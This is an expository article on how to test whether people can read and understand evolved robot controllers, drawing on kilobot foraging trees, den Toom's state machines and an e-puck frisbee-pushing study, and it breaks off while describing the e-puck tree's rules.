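# Measuring whether people understand evolved robot controllers

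## Evolved controllers, and the difference between reading one and understanding it

A robot's controller is the program or network that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. People write most controllers. In evolutionary robotics, the engineer writes only a score for the task, called the fitness, and a computer searches for a controller by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping those that score best. Researchers have evolved controllers for small wheeled robots, swarms and a two-armed mobile robot. Many of them describe the results as human-readable, interpretable or understandable, usually because a tree, a set of rules or a short program looks easier to follow than a neural network. Whether people who read such a controller can tell what the robot will do is a separate question, and answering it requires testing people.

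### How evolution produces a controller

Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, evolved a foraging controller for kilobots, cheap robots that move on two vibrating motors and exchange infrared messages over about 100 millimetres. Twenty-five kilobots, all running the same controller, start in a circular nest. A 100-millimetre gap separates the nest from a food region around it. A robot that enters the food region counts as carrying food, and it delivers the food by returning to the nest.

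The search works on a population, here of 25 candidate controllers. Each candidate runs in simulation ten times, for 300 simulated seconds each time, and earns a fitness:

fitness = k × (food collected ÷ food possible), with food possible = n × v × t ÷ 2d

Here n is the number of robots, v is their average speed, t is the length of the test and d is the distance between nest and food. At the simulated forward speed of 8 millimetres a second, the ceiling is 300 items. The factor k is 1 for small trees and falls to 0 as a tree fills the robot's memory.

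In the selection step that follows, the three best candidates pass into the next generation unchanged, and the algorithm fills each remaining place by drawing three candidates and taking the fittest. Crossover then exchanges branches between pairs of the chosen candidates, with a probability of 0.8. Mutation may replace a branch with a new random one (probability 0.05), shrink a branch (0.1), swap a node for another that takes the same arguments (0.5) or alter a constant (0.5). The new generation goes back into the simulator and the loop repeats, in this experiment for 200 generations. Jones and colleagues ran the procedure 25 times, which took 1.1 million simulations. Their best tree scored 0.075 in simulation and 0.058 on real kilobots, or roughly 22 and 17 items of food.

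Other researchers keep the same evolutionary loop but change what it evolves or how it produces new candidates. Adami, Synodinos and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots*, evolved a ranked list of tasks for a real two-armed robot, using a cost function that weighs precision, safety, ease of movement and time. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had a large language model write new candidates as Python functions, whereas older methods make random edits. Evolution is attractive for its performance as much as its convenience. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) cites several studies in which evolved trees beat manual designs, though more of the test cases still come from video games than from robots.

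### The forms a controller takes

The neural network is the oldest of the common forms, and *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) still lists it among the most studied for swarms. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2003), Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag evolved one for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Eight infrared readings feed 20 hidden units, which feed two outputs, the speeds of the left and right wheels. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a transformed sum. The controller is a list of about 220 weights.

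A state machine has a set of states, each with its own behaviour, and rules for switching between them. *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (2025) describes a hand-written one that imitates army ants. A robot in the Moving state wanders. When it meets a robot of the other type, it switches to Walling, stands still and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, it switches to avoiding the other robot, and once they are a safe distance apart, it goes back to Moving. Researchers have also evolved state machines for foraging.

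A behaviour tree has conditions and actions at its leaves. At regular intervals, twice a second on the kilobots, a signal called a "tick" starts at the root and passes down the tree. Every node it reaches returns success, failure or, if an action is still under way, running. The inner nodes control where the tick goes. A sequence ticks its children from left to right for as long as they succeed. A selector, which some authors call a fallback, ticks its children from left to right until one succeeds.

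| Node | Returns success when | Returns failure when | Returns running when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | every child has succeeded | one child fails | the current child is running |
| Selector | one child succeeds | every child has failed | the current child is running |

The best kilobot tree, after Jones and colleagues had simplified it by hand, comes to this in words:

- Selector
  - Sequence: check that the robot is outside the food region; move forward.
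  - Sequence: turn left; check that the food is getting no nearer; forward; left; forward; check the food again; forward; forward.
  - Sequence: turn left; check, up to five times, that the distance to the nest has just dropped by more than 59 millimetres; turn left.

Outside the food region, the first check succeeds and the robot moves forward. Inside it, the check fails, so the first sequence fails and the selector passes the tick to the second sequence.

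A symbolic formula computes the command directly from the readings. For example, a robot that measures free space on both sides might use the formula turn rate = 0.8 × (space on the left − space on the right), where positive values mean a left turn. With half a metre on the left and 0.2 on the right, the robot turns left at 0.24. Symbolic regression searches for both the shape of such a formula and its constants, usually trading accuracy against simplicity. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) applies this method to models of how a robot moves, rather than to controllers, and describes its advantage as letting people inspect the resulting expressions directly.

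### Why the result can be hard to understand

Evolution selects controllers by their score alone, so the result has no designer's intention for a reader to recover. This matters most when the parts have names. Montague, Hart and Paechter, in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, first evolved small trees for jobs such as "go to food" and "reduce density", then evolved a larger tree that calls them. In the foraging tree they print, a robot that already has food may run "go to food". They can only speculate that the subtree serves simply to move the robot along.

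In a stronger example from Godzik and colleagues, a robot had to explore while keeping its battery charged at a spot marked by a light. An evolved supervisor chose among four behaviours evolved earlier: obstacle avoidance, light following, area sweeping and stop. The best supervisor almost never used light following. When the light came into view, the robot turned using "stop" and then drove to the light using "obstacle avoidance". The fitness function for "stop" had penalised only movement of the robot's centre, and every version that evolved spins rapidly on the spot. The task rewarded speed, and light following was slower than obstacle avoidance. A reader who trusted the labels would have predicted that the robot would stand still when the light came into view.

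In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short rationale for every candidate program, so an evolved controller has something like a stated intention. It remains open whether that rationale is also why the program scores well, and a reader may trust it for the same reason that one trusts the label "stop".

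Bloat is the accumulation of parts that add nothing to what an evolved program does. The kilobot tree had 24 lines as evolved and 18 after Jones and colleagues removed the redundant ones. One of the deleted lines tested whether the change in distance to the nest was at least as large as itself. Other lines compared readings with memory entries that the tree never writes, which therefore always hold zero. In the tree by Montague and colleagues, every action returns success, so whatever follows an action under a selector never runs. These trees are small; Jones and colleagues estimate that a kilobot's memory has room for about 140 nodes. *EvoSpeak* (2025), which concerns evolved decision rules outside robotics, describes how such trees, though interpretable in principle, often grow so large and deeply nested that people struggle to follow them.

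The usual remedy is to penalize size. Kobilov and Lan (2025), in *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming*, subtract half a point of fitness for every node and award 100 points for putting a cube in its place. However, strict size limits can remove useful building blocks along with the parts that do nothing.

A controller may also depend on quirks of the simulator. Godzik and colleagues tried to evolve obstacle avoidance by rewarding high speed with both wheels turning at the same rate, and by ending a trial when the robot hit something. Half of the runs with labelled actions produced a robot that switched between full speed forward and full speed backward at every opportunity. The simulator did not model inertia, so this jitter did not lower the robot's fitness, and the robot never reached a wall. The researchers stopped the jitter by rewarding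 only forward motion. The simulator's physics explains the jitter, but a person who has only the controller would not look there.

Swarm controllers are harder still to understand because no line of the controller describes what the group does. Kilobots, for example, have no sensor for direction and estimate their distance to the food and the nest from messages they relay to one another. One robot's readings therefore depend on where the others are, and its next move changes the others' readings.

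### Readable and understandable

Papers in this field use "readable", "interpretable" and "understandable" almost interchangeably, so anyone testing whether a controller has these qualities must first define the terms. As working definitions, a controller is *readable* if a person can follow its notation well enough to work out the next command from given sensor readings, and *understandable* if a person can predict and explain its behaviour over time in situations they have not been shown before.

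Both are related to two notions from machine learning that Zachary Lipton described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Simulatability is how well a person can reproduce a model's output from its input in reasonable time. Decomposability is the extent to which each part of a model has a meaning that a person can state. Readability is close to simulatability for a single step. The Khepera network can't be simulated in reasonable time, because a person with a calculator would need about two hundred multiplications to work out the wheel speeds for one instant of driving. It also does poorly on decomposability, since hardly anyone could say what a particular weight is for.

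A controller can be simulatable and decomposable without being understandable. Its output moves the robot, which changes the readings that produce the next output. The made-up steering formula is as simulatable as a controller can be, and each of its terms has a plain meaning. But when the robot faces a flat wall head on, it measures equal space on both sides, the formula gives a turn rate of zero, and the robot drives into the wall. A person can read the formula correctly and still fail to foresee this. Decomposability can even mislead, as with the spinning "stop", where people can state a meaning for the part but that meaning is wrong for what the part does in that controller.

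Understanding a controller depends only partly on being able to read it. People may learn to predict a robot's behavior by watching it, without following any of its program. A test has to measure how well reading a controller in a given notation helps people understand it.

### Three levels at which a reader can be right or wrong

When the kilobot is in the gap between nest and food, its next command is usually "forward", as the first line of the tree suggests. But the nodes in this tree have memory. If an action is running, the next tick resumes at that action and skips the earlier checks. A robot that has just left the food region halfway through the second sequence will finish that sequence first, so the same sensor readings can produce a left turn. A fair question about the robot's next command has to state the controller's stored position as well as the sensor readings.

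**One robot's path over time.** Jones and colleagues clearly describe how a kilobot without neighbours behaves. It moves forward until it is in the food, turns and advances until it is out again, and then moves forward, "likely hitting the nest region". This description fits the paths they plotted from simulation, but the tree leaves out some of what determines a path. After one generation, the best controllers only moved forward, yet they reached a fitness of about 0.03. They collected food because the simulator reproduces a fault of real kilobots, which do not drive straight, so some curve out of the nest, through the food and back. Someone who knows only that the command is "forward" will wrongly predict that the robots travel in a straight line and collect no food.

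Even the people who built the system may have misread the third sequence of this 18-line tree. Jones and colleagues argue that its check always fails, because a kilobot would have to cover 59 millimetres in the half second between updates and, at 8 millimetres a second, it covers only 4. But the robot estimates its distance from messages. According to the same paper, a robot outside the nest that receives no messages assumes a distance of 500 millimetres, and the controller averages the estimate over five updates. If a neighbour then comes into range and relays a distance of 150 millimetres, the average falls by 70 millimetres in one update, even if the robot is standing still. If this reading is right, the check can succeed and the final left turn can run. The effect on foraging is probably slight, but Jones and colleagues had no independent test that would have caught such a mistake.

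Jones and colleagues say that understanding an evolved tree does not make it possible to predict the swarm behaviour that emerges from the robots' interactions, though they expect it to help. In the simulations in *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-style Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022), reading one controller would lead to the wrong answer about the group. There, 100 agents exchange and evolve programs while they work, and a foraging run counts as a success if the group brings home more than 80 per cent of the food. Across foraging and a second task, clearing debris from the nest, the groups succeeded in 75 per cent of 64 runs.

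Foraging needs at least four subtasks: finding the site, picking up an object, returning and dropping it. Yet of the 3,235 different programs that evolved in 100 further experiments, 97.8 per cent contained one subtask and 2 per cent contained two. The groups succeeded because agents kept changing programs. When Neupane and Goodrich stopped evolution and filled a group with 100 copies of the fittest agent, the group failed at both tasks. A person could read the fittest program correctly and still wrongly conclude that it explained the group's success.

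An answer at one of these levels cannot replace an answer at another. A paper that shows its tree is easy to trace provides evidence about the next command, but "understandable", as defined above, concerns at least the path.

### Claims made from the notation

Godzik and colleagues already hoped in 2003 that labelled actions would make evolved controllers intelligible. They argued from the form of the outputs that a network producing wheel speeds resembles machine code, while one producing "forward" or "left" should be easier to interpret. But they learned what they did about "stop" by analysing a running robot, plotting how often the supervisor called each behaviour and comparing speeds.

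The kilobot paper calls its tree "compact and understandable" and supports this with the tree itself, the simplification by hand and the explanation quoted in part above. This evidence shows that people who know the robot, the task and the notation could produce a mostly convincing account of one small controller, but it includes no participants, no questions with right answers and no second tree. Jones (2020) makes the same claim in the title of a doctoral thesis, *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, and bases it on the trees' modular, hierarchical form and on automatic tools that simplify large trees. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*, Hogg, Harvey and colleagues (2021) evolved what they call human-readable strategies for directing a swarm and examined the trees next to simulations of the swarm "to enable clear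 understanding". Because the simulations were also in view, it is hard to tell how much of the understanding comes from the trees.

Montague and colleagues open by stating that humans can easily interpret behaviour trees. Their section on readability gives one example, a tree pruned by hand and translated into two sentences of English. The example illustrates the gap between reading a controller and understanding it, because they can put the tree into words but can only speculate about why one of its main branches, "go to food", is there.

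Papers from 2025 and 2026 still make this argument. Hu and colleagues write that expressing policies in code makes them "human-readable, easy to debug". They base this conclusion on the choice of Python. Their tasks are a simulated moon lander and racing car. Guo and colleagues used the same lander and obtained a 59-line program that they say engineers can directly inspect, understand and modify. They name two measures of interpretability, lines of code and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program), but report results only for lines of code. Those results are inconsistent, since a table gives 30 to 50 lines for the programs from their shorter search and the discussion gives 80. Nobody other than the researchers had to answer a question about the code.

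The published excerpt of the lander program is readable. It divides the descent into three altitude bands and compares speed, tilt and position with fixed thresholds, so anyone who knows a little programming can find the next command in a few seconds. The program lands successfully 70 per cent of the time. An engineer who had to certify it would want to know which starting conditions lead to the failures, but the excerpt does not show this.

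Other papers now make the claim only in passing. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) calls programs an established route to interpretable policies (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions). *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) states that evolved programs can improve interpretability significantly over deep reinforcement learning, and *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes earlier evolved policies as "small, interpretable". Kobilov and Lan instead recommend behaviour trees for being modular, flexible and reusable, qualities that do not depend on a human reader. These few papers show that the argument from notation is still current, but not how common either practice is.

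The reason also doesn't seem to be that roboticists never ask people questions. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of behaviour trees and added a questionnaire and expert interviews. They asked which kinds of adaptation robots need and how well behaviour trees support them. They took the trees' readability from the literature as a background fact.

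## Stating the claim, and choosing the people, controllers and comparisons

Claims that rest on notation alone are common well beyond evolutionary robotics. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a literature database and confirmed a test on people in 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for such tests only in papers whose titles or abstracts contain phrases like "user evaluation". Some of the papers they marked as untested described their methods as explainable by design and therefore needing no experiment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts user studies in 55 of 238 works, or 23 per cent.

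### Turning the claim into a testable sentence

"This controller is understandable" can't be tested as it stands, because no result would contradict it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite earlier work arguing that an evaluation of interpretability holds only for particular users, a particular application and a particular definition. A testable version therefore has to state who understands the controller, what they can do, how well, after how much study, and compared with what. For the kilobot tree, "compact and understandable" might become:

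> After 20 minutes with the 18-line tree, robotics students who have never seen this swarm can predict the region where a lone kilobot will most likely be 30 seconds later. They are right in at least 80 per cent of new situations, and at least 15 percentage points more often than students who spent the 20 minutes watching videos of the robot.

The numbers are invented, but a real study would need to justify each of them. The 80 per cent should depend on how many wrong predictions are acceptable when the robot is in use. It also has to be well above what guessing achieves. With three regions, a guesser is right a third of the time, and more often if the robot spends most of its time in one of them. "A lone kilobot" and "30 seconds later" limit the claim to the path of one robot.

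The verb in the claim also matters. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who do consult people often ask how confident they are or how well they think they understand, which yields opinions. If the claim is that people "can say which region", their answers can be marked right or wrong.

Published claims often contain only part of such a sentence. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on learned programs that choose between scheduling rules, states that users can step through a few conditions and trace which rule the program selects. This claim gives a task and, vaguely, an audience, but no accuracy, study time or comparison. The paper leaves studies with people to future work. One of its printed conditions adds a constant to five weighted features and checks whether the total exceeds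 zero, so it is unclear how quickly or reliably people would trace it. Even if people traced the program perfectly, that would show only that it is readable.

Other claims bundle several abilities. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* credits readability with enabling manual and automated editing, analysis and validation. Automated editing needs no human reader. For a human reader, editing, analysis and validation are separate claims, since a person may be able to change a threshold in a tree and still miss the situation in which the robot gets stuck.

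### The engineer, the operator and the bystander

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system, including building it, operating it, auditing it and being affected by its decisions. People in different roles have different goals, so they need to understand different things. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that applies the same idea to robots and other autonomous systems, with separate levels of transparency for end users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

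An engineer checking an evolved controller has its text, a simulator and perhaps several days. Before deployment, they need to find the situations in which the robot fails. For the evolved lander program, a suitable test would be to give engineers a set of starting conditions and ask them which ones end in a crash. Another would be to plant a fault in the controller and record whether they find it.

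An operator supervises the robot while it works and has to decide, often within seconds, whether to step in. The operator therefore needs to predict the next half minute or so and notice when the robot departs from what it normally does. At one level of the draft standard, the robot must answer "what would you do if …?" questions, such as Winfield and colleagues' example of a person asking a care robot what it would do if they fell. However, an assessor only checks that the robot has this function, so a robot could reach the level even if its users still predict it badly. In a test of understanding, the operator answers the question instead, for example by predicting what the robot will do if someone blocks the corridor.

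Bystanders have no training, no access to the controller and only a few seconds to work out whether the robot will stop or cross their path. A tidy behaviour tree can't help people who never see it, so a claim based on the controller's notation does not apply to bystanders. Designers help them in other ways. The experiment in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* followed the published version of the standard, IEEE 7001-2021, by having a robot give more information during the interaction, supported by gestures and signs in the room.

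Researchers need to recruit participants from the audience they named in their claim. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with human tests did not report how many people took part. Many of the 128 used college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and several relied on two or three specialists. Students are a reasonable sample if the claim is about students. Members of the laboratory that evolved the controller are a poor sample for almost any claim, because they know the task and may want the method to succeed.

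Prior experience can also differ between groups by chance. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people predicted the moves of a game-playing agent. The researchers recorded each person's experience with similar games and checked afterwards that the experienced players, 78 per cent of participants, were spread evenly across the groups. Researchers running a robot study could record programming and robotics experience in the same way, and balance the groups before the study starts.

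### Three levels of evaluation

Testing engineers on real certification work is expensive, so most studies will use something simpler. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation that differ in how closely they resemble real use.

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. Safety engineers might review evolved controllers before release, with the number of genuine faults they find as the result.
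- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might watch a simulated robot approach an obstacle and predict which way it will turn.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a number such as the size of the tree stands in for understandability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the claim should match the type of evaluation. If lay people predict a simulated robot's behavior well, that supports a claim about lay people and prediction. It gives some reason to expect that engineers could find faults, but doesn't establish that they can. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a measure that doesn't involve people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. They also allow such a measure when a method is immature or when testing people would be unethical.

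The simplified task must be chosen carefully when the model drives a robot. One task suggested for the human-grounded level is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from an explanation and an input. *ReShap* (2026) uses a task of this type for learned policies that play Atari games. People see selected game states together with the policy and say which action it takes. For a robot controller, the same task would have people predict the next motor command, which would measure only readability. A test of understanding has to include questions about the robot's path.

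Lay people also have to learn the notation first. If they don't know what a selector does, we can't conclude much about the controller from their wrong answers. A short quiz on an unrelated tree can separate people who haven't learned the notation from those who have but still mispredict the robot. Study time has to fit the audience too. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a quick decision at a bedside with a scientist's hours of inspection, and an operator similarly has less time than a certifying engineer.

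### Comparison conditions

Suppose people who have read a controller answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly. They may have learned the answers from the controller, guessed them from the robot's task, or picked them up from a video. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to groups that receive different material.

| What the group receives | Explanation that the comparison can rule out |
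|---|---|
| A description of the robot and task only | Common sense was enough to answer the questions |
| The description and video of the robot | People learned the behaviour by watching |
| The description and the controller's text | The text is useful only alongside video |
| The description, text and video | The text helps only people who cannot watch the robot |
| A hand-written controller in the same notation, with video | The notation or the questions cause the mistakes, whoever or whatever produced the controller |
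| An evolved neural network of equal fitness, with video | People would have done equally well with a network |

The group without information should not be able to learn about the controller during the test. In the game study with 124 people, each group received a map of what the agent attended to, bars showing its expected score, both, or neither. After each prediction, all participants saw what the agent had done, so the group with neither explanation could learn by watching over 14 decisions. This makes it closer to a video group. It is a sensible control for measuring what explanations add to observation, but it can't show how much people knew beforehand.

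The number of possible answers also affects this baseline. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses a study with the same four conditions and an agent that had four possible actions. A random guess is right a quarter of the time in that study, but less than 1 per cent of the time in the paper's other study, which had 144 possible actions.

For claims about notation, the most informative comparison is between text with video and video alone, because an operator or engineer can usually watch the robot. If the text helps people who have no video but adds nothing for those who do, reading is a substitute for watching. This may still be valuable when the robot is dangerous or slow to run, but it is a narrower claim than most papers make. Both groups should have the same total study time; otherwise the group with more material may do better only because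 it studied longer.

The video group's task should also fit the claim. In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024), 22 people watched robot trajectories and then predicted the next three actions from five starting states. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), people watched clips of robots moving through crowds and then picked the better robot. Someone can judge correctly which robot is better without knowing what either will do next, so only the first task fits a claim about prediction.

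A hand-written controller in the same notation shows how well people do when somebody designed the parts for a purpose. If people predict the hand-written tree well and the evolved one badly, the obstacle is not behaviour trees in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a human-written explanation as a baseline, which here could be a paragraph of plain English about the evolved controller. If that paragraph helps people as much as the tree does, they may not need the tree.

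Including a neural network tests the comparison that most researchers have in mind when they choose trees or rules, but this comparison is also the easiest to rig. Suh and colleagues describe studies that asked people to choose between the researchers' method and a clearly worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. A printout of 220 weights would be an equally weak alternative, since no engineer would try to understand a network that way. So the network group should see the same amount of video as the tree group, along with whatever plots or summaries an engineer would normally use.

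### Den Toom's state machines

A researcher can choose a notation because it is clear, only to find that evolution barely uses the features that make it clear. den Toom (2019), in the master's thesis *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*, chose state machines because people should be able to study them one state at a time. The robot, tested only in simulation, had two driven wheels, 12 distance sensors and 12 light sensors. Each state contained a small network that computed the wheel speeds directly from weighted sums of the 24 readings. The controller changed state according to rules that compared individual readings with thresholds. Both the states and the rules were evolved, in ten runs for each type of controller, with 100 candidates and 100 generations per run.

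In the first task, "come-and-go", the robot had to drive to a light and then get as far away from it as possible. This seems to call for at least two states, because the same light readings require opposite movements before and after the robot reaches the light. Den Toom then ran the evolved machines in 1,000 simulations with random starts:

| | Three-state machines | Five-state machines |
|---|---|---|
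| Average number of states used | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Time in the most-used state | 99.0% | 99.9% |

One per cent of a simulation was about six time steps, too few to change the robot's behaviour much. Neither the controllers nor the neural networks evolved for comparison solved the task, so this result alone might reflect a failed search.

The state machines did better in the second task, where the robot had to reach a light without hitting obstacles. They scored about as well as the networks, but only two of the ten three-state machines changed state in any of the four training layouts. Den Toom then started evolution from a hand-designed machine with one state for driving to the light and two for avoiding obstacles. This machine changed state in three of the four layouts, but within five generations most of the candidates no longer made those changes. The final controllers spent about 98 per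 cent of their time in one state.

The likely reason is that the fitness function rewarded only performance, and a single state performed just as well. Adding a rule for changing state can also alter the whole behaviour at once, which makes small improvements hard to find. A variant in which a network chose the next state produced more switching, but den Toom concedes that it makes the changes of state harder to understand. In one of those controllers, the most-used state usually drove the robot into a wall when run on its own, and switching to the other states prevented the collision, so studying that controller one state at a time would be misleading.

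Without testing any participants, Den Toom argues in the thesis that state machines are understandable because they are modular, and ends by calling for measures of understandability, such as a modularity score. A score computed from the diagram would count states that the robot almost never enters. A three-state machine of this type has 50 numbers in each state and up to six rules for changing state. If the robot stays in one state, only that state's 50 numbers affect its movements, and they form a single-layer neural network. For most of the controllers, an experiment comparing these state machines with neural networks would therefore compare one neural network with another. Before recruiting participants, researchers should run each controller and record how much time it spends in each state or branch.

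### Choosing and matching the controllers

Evolution starts from random candidates, so separate runs produce different controllers. Den Toom repeated the ten five-state runs on come-and-go and got completely different outcomes. A study of one controller can support a claim about that controller, but for a claim about evolved state machines or evolved trees in general, participants need to see controllers from several runs. A later section covers how many.

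Researchers tend to want to show the controller that is easiest to explain. In den Toom's second task, that might have been one of the two machines that changed state. Evolution did produce it, but it would have been unrepresentative, because eight of the ten runs produced nothing like it. Picking the neatest controller for a test with people causes the same bias, because the features that make it look neat, such as few conditions and sensible-looking branches, probably also make it easier to predict. The average score would then overstate how well people understand the controllers that evolution usually produces.

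The remedy is to fix a selection rule before looking at the controllers. A simple rule is to take the fittest controller from every run, drop those below a minimum fitness stated in advance, and draw at random from the rest if there are too many. Researchers should report how many runs fell short of the minimum.

Controllers in different notations also need similar fitness. A robot that only spins on the spot is useless but perfectly predictable, so people might predict a weak tree better than a capable network just because its robot does less. Scores from evolution are a poor basis for matching, since the winner of a run was partly lucky in the situations it met. Kohler and colleagues, working with learned policies, chose the best policy of each type and then measured its performance on 100 new episodes. Researchers can do the same for evolved controllers, then pair each tree with the network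 whose new score is closest and leave out any tree whose closest network falls outside a margin set beforehand.

The new runs should resemble the situations in the questions, because two controllers that match on the training layouts may differ widely in the situations that participants have to predict. Den Toom compared the two machines that changed state with the two best that did not. On the training layouts, the machines that stayed in one state scored higher, averaging about 349 against 310. On layouts with randomly placed obstacles, the machines that changed state did better, averaging 431 against 383 and reaching the light in 141 of 200 runs against 121.

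Controllers with equal fitness can still behave differently. One robot may drive straight to the light while another follows the walls, and one may be much harder to predict than the other even though their scores are the same. The video group should therefore see every controller in the study, to show how predictable each one is without its text. Another option is to give different notations nearly the same behaviour. Kohler and colleagues trained decision trees, linear formulas and small networks to copy the actions of one larger network. This allows a cleaner comparison of notations, but the copies are no longer evolved controllers, and on simulated walking robots and Atari games they performed worse on average than the originals.

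## Simplifying a controller and working out what it does

Participants who receive an evolved controller that still contains bloat will spend much of their study time working out which lines to ignore. If they then answer a question wrongly, they may have misjudged the robot or run out of time. Researchers therefore simplify the controller first. Their findings then apply only to evolved controllers after simplification, so they have to report who or what did the simplifying. The people who simplify a controller often go on to explain it, and those explanations are the best evidence so far that anybody can understand an evolved controller.

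### Removing what has no effect

In the doctoral thesis on human-understandable trees, Jones gives a set of rules for shrinking a behaviour tree without changing what the robot does. To apply them, a program needs to know two things about each part of the tree: whether it can change anything (an action can, a check cannot) and whether it always succeeds or always fails. The main rules are:

- In a sequence, delete everything after a part that always fails, because the tick never gets that far.
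- In a selector, delete everything after a part that always succeeds, for the same reason.
- Delete a check that always succeeds from a sequence, and a check that always fails from a selector, unless it comes last.
- Replace a sequence or selector that has only one child with that child.
- Merge a sequence nested directly inside another sequence, and do the same for selectors.

Take a made-up tree of seven nodes, in which movements always succeed:

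- Selector
  - Sequence: check for something blue ahead; always fail; turn left.
  - Move forward.
  - Turn right.

The program deletes "turn left" because it comes after a node that always fails. It then deletes the rest of the sequence, which can only fail and changes nothing. It also deletes "turn right", which comes after an action that always succeeds. The selector now has one child, so the whole tree reduces to "move forward". One deletion often makes another possible, so the program reapplies the rules until nothing changes. Jones's program reduced nine evolved trees of 56 to 235 nodes to between 13 and 46 nodes each.

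Each rule preserves behaviour, but the program that applies the rules may contain mistakes. Jones, Winfield and colleagues looked for such mistakes in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019) by simulating nine robots for 60 seconds with the original tree and then with the reduced one. Each simulation logged every object's position and heading, every sensor reading and every motor command. Any difference between the two logs meant that the trees were not equivalent. This test works only if both simulations start from the same positions and use the same simulated noise.

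These robots update their controllers ten times a second, so a pair of matching logs covers 5,400 updates. A wrongly deleted branch would still go undetected if the situation that triggers it never came up in that minute. Before a study with participants, researchers should repeat the comparison from many starting positions, including every situation they plan to ask about. The comparison also finds duplicates. In one run, Jones and colleagues found two trees that differed only in branches that never ran, so a study that used both would be showing people the same controller twice.

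The rules account for success and failure but not for the values that a tree stores, so they can simplify a tree only so far. The program cut the tree that Jones and colleagues analysed from 134 nodes to 20, but Jones writes that even then it was not immediately obvious what the tree did. The remaining cuts were manual. One removed a subtree that only stored a value that another part of the tree always overwrote before using it. The resulting version has nine nodes, and Jones confirmed that it behaves identically.

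In the journal article, Jones and colleagues report reducing a tree from 134 nodes to 9 and credit automatic methods. But a researcher who relied on that account and used only the program would give participants a tree more than twice that size. Shortening it to nine nodes takes an expert, so any claim that depends on the nine-node version also depends on having one available.

### Nine robots and a frisbee

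The nine robots were e-pucks, small two-wheeled research robots, with an extra computer on board. They shared an arena of 2 by 1.5 metres with a blue plastic frisbee and had to push it towards one end, which we can call west. The basic fitness is

fitness = distance the frisbee moves west ÷ (duration × top speed of a robot)

A fitness of 0.3 means that the frisbee moved west at 30 per cent of a robot's top speed, which is 0.13 metres a second. During evolution, a tree lost one point of fitness if the frisbee never moved, and part of its fitness if it filled more than half of the memory.

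Each robot's camera detects whether anything blue is in the left, centre or right third of its view. Infrared sensors detect walls and other robots within a few centimetres, but the frisbee is too low for them to detect. A motion-tracking system gives each robot a compass heading and the positions of its neighbours.

Evolution took place on the robots themselves. Each robot kept a population of 256 trees, tested them in simulation and sent copies of its best tree to the others. Every two minutes, it loaded its current best tree and used it in the arena. Each run lasted 16 minutes. Jones reports 29 runs, but he discarded nine because of flat batteries or an unreliable wireless connection.

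In the remaining 20 runs, final fitness in simulation averaged 0.21 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. The real swarms averaged 0.085 in their last two minutes, and in four runs the frisbee moved east over that period.

To choose a tree to analyse, Jones and colleagues took the 33 two-minute periods in which the real fitness exceeded 0.1 and grouped them by features such as how much the robots used their motors and how many robots stayed close to the frisbee. They picked the final period of the run with the highest fitness in simulation, partly because a single tree dominated it, controlling seven of the nine robots. This swarm was probably easier to explain than most, because in 16 of the 20 runs the nine robots were using at least seven trees between them, although some may have been duplicates.

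### The two rules, B1 and B2

A robot with the nine-node tree first avoids collisions. If there is nothing to avoid, it follows one of two rules, depending on whether it sees something blue straight ahead. Both rules set a target, an arrow that gives the direction in which the robot should move:

- B1, with blue straight ahead:
  - forward part of the target = blue(left) − 20.7 × east(forward)
  - leftward part of the target = obstacle(forward) + 6.5 × east(left)
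- B2, otherwise:
  - target = an arrow of length 1 pointing 39° to the left + 12.3 × blue

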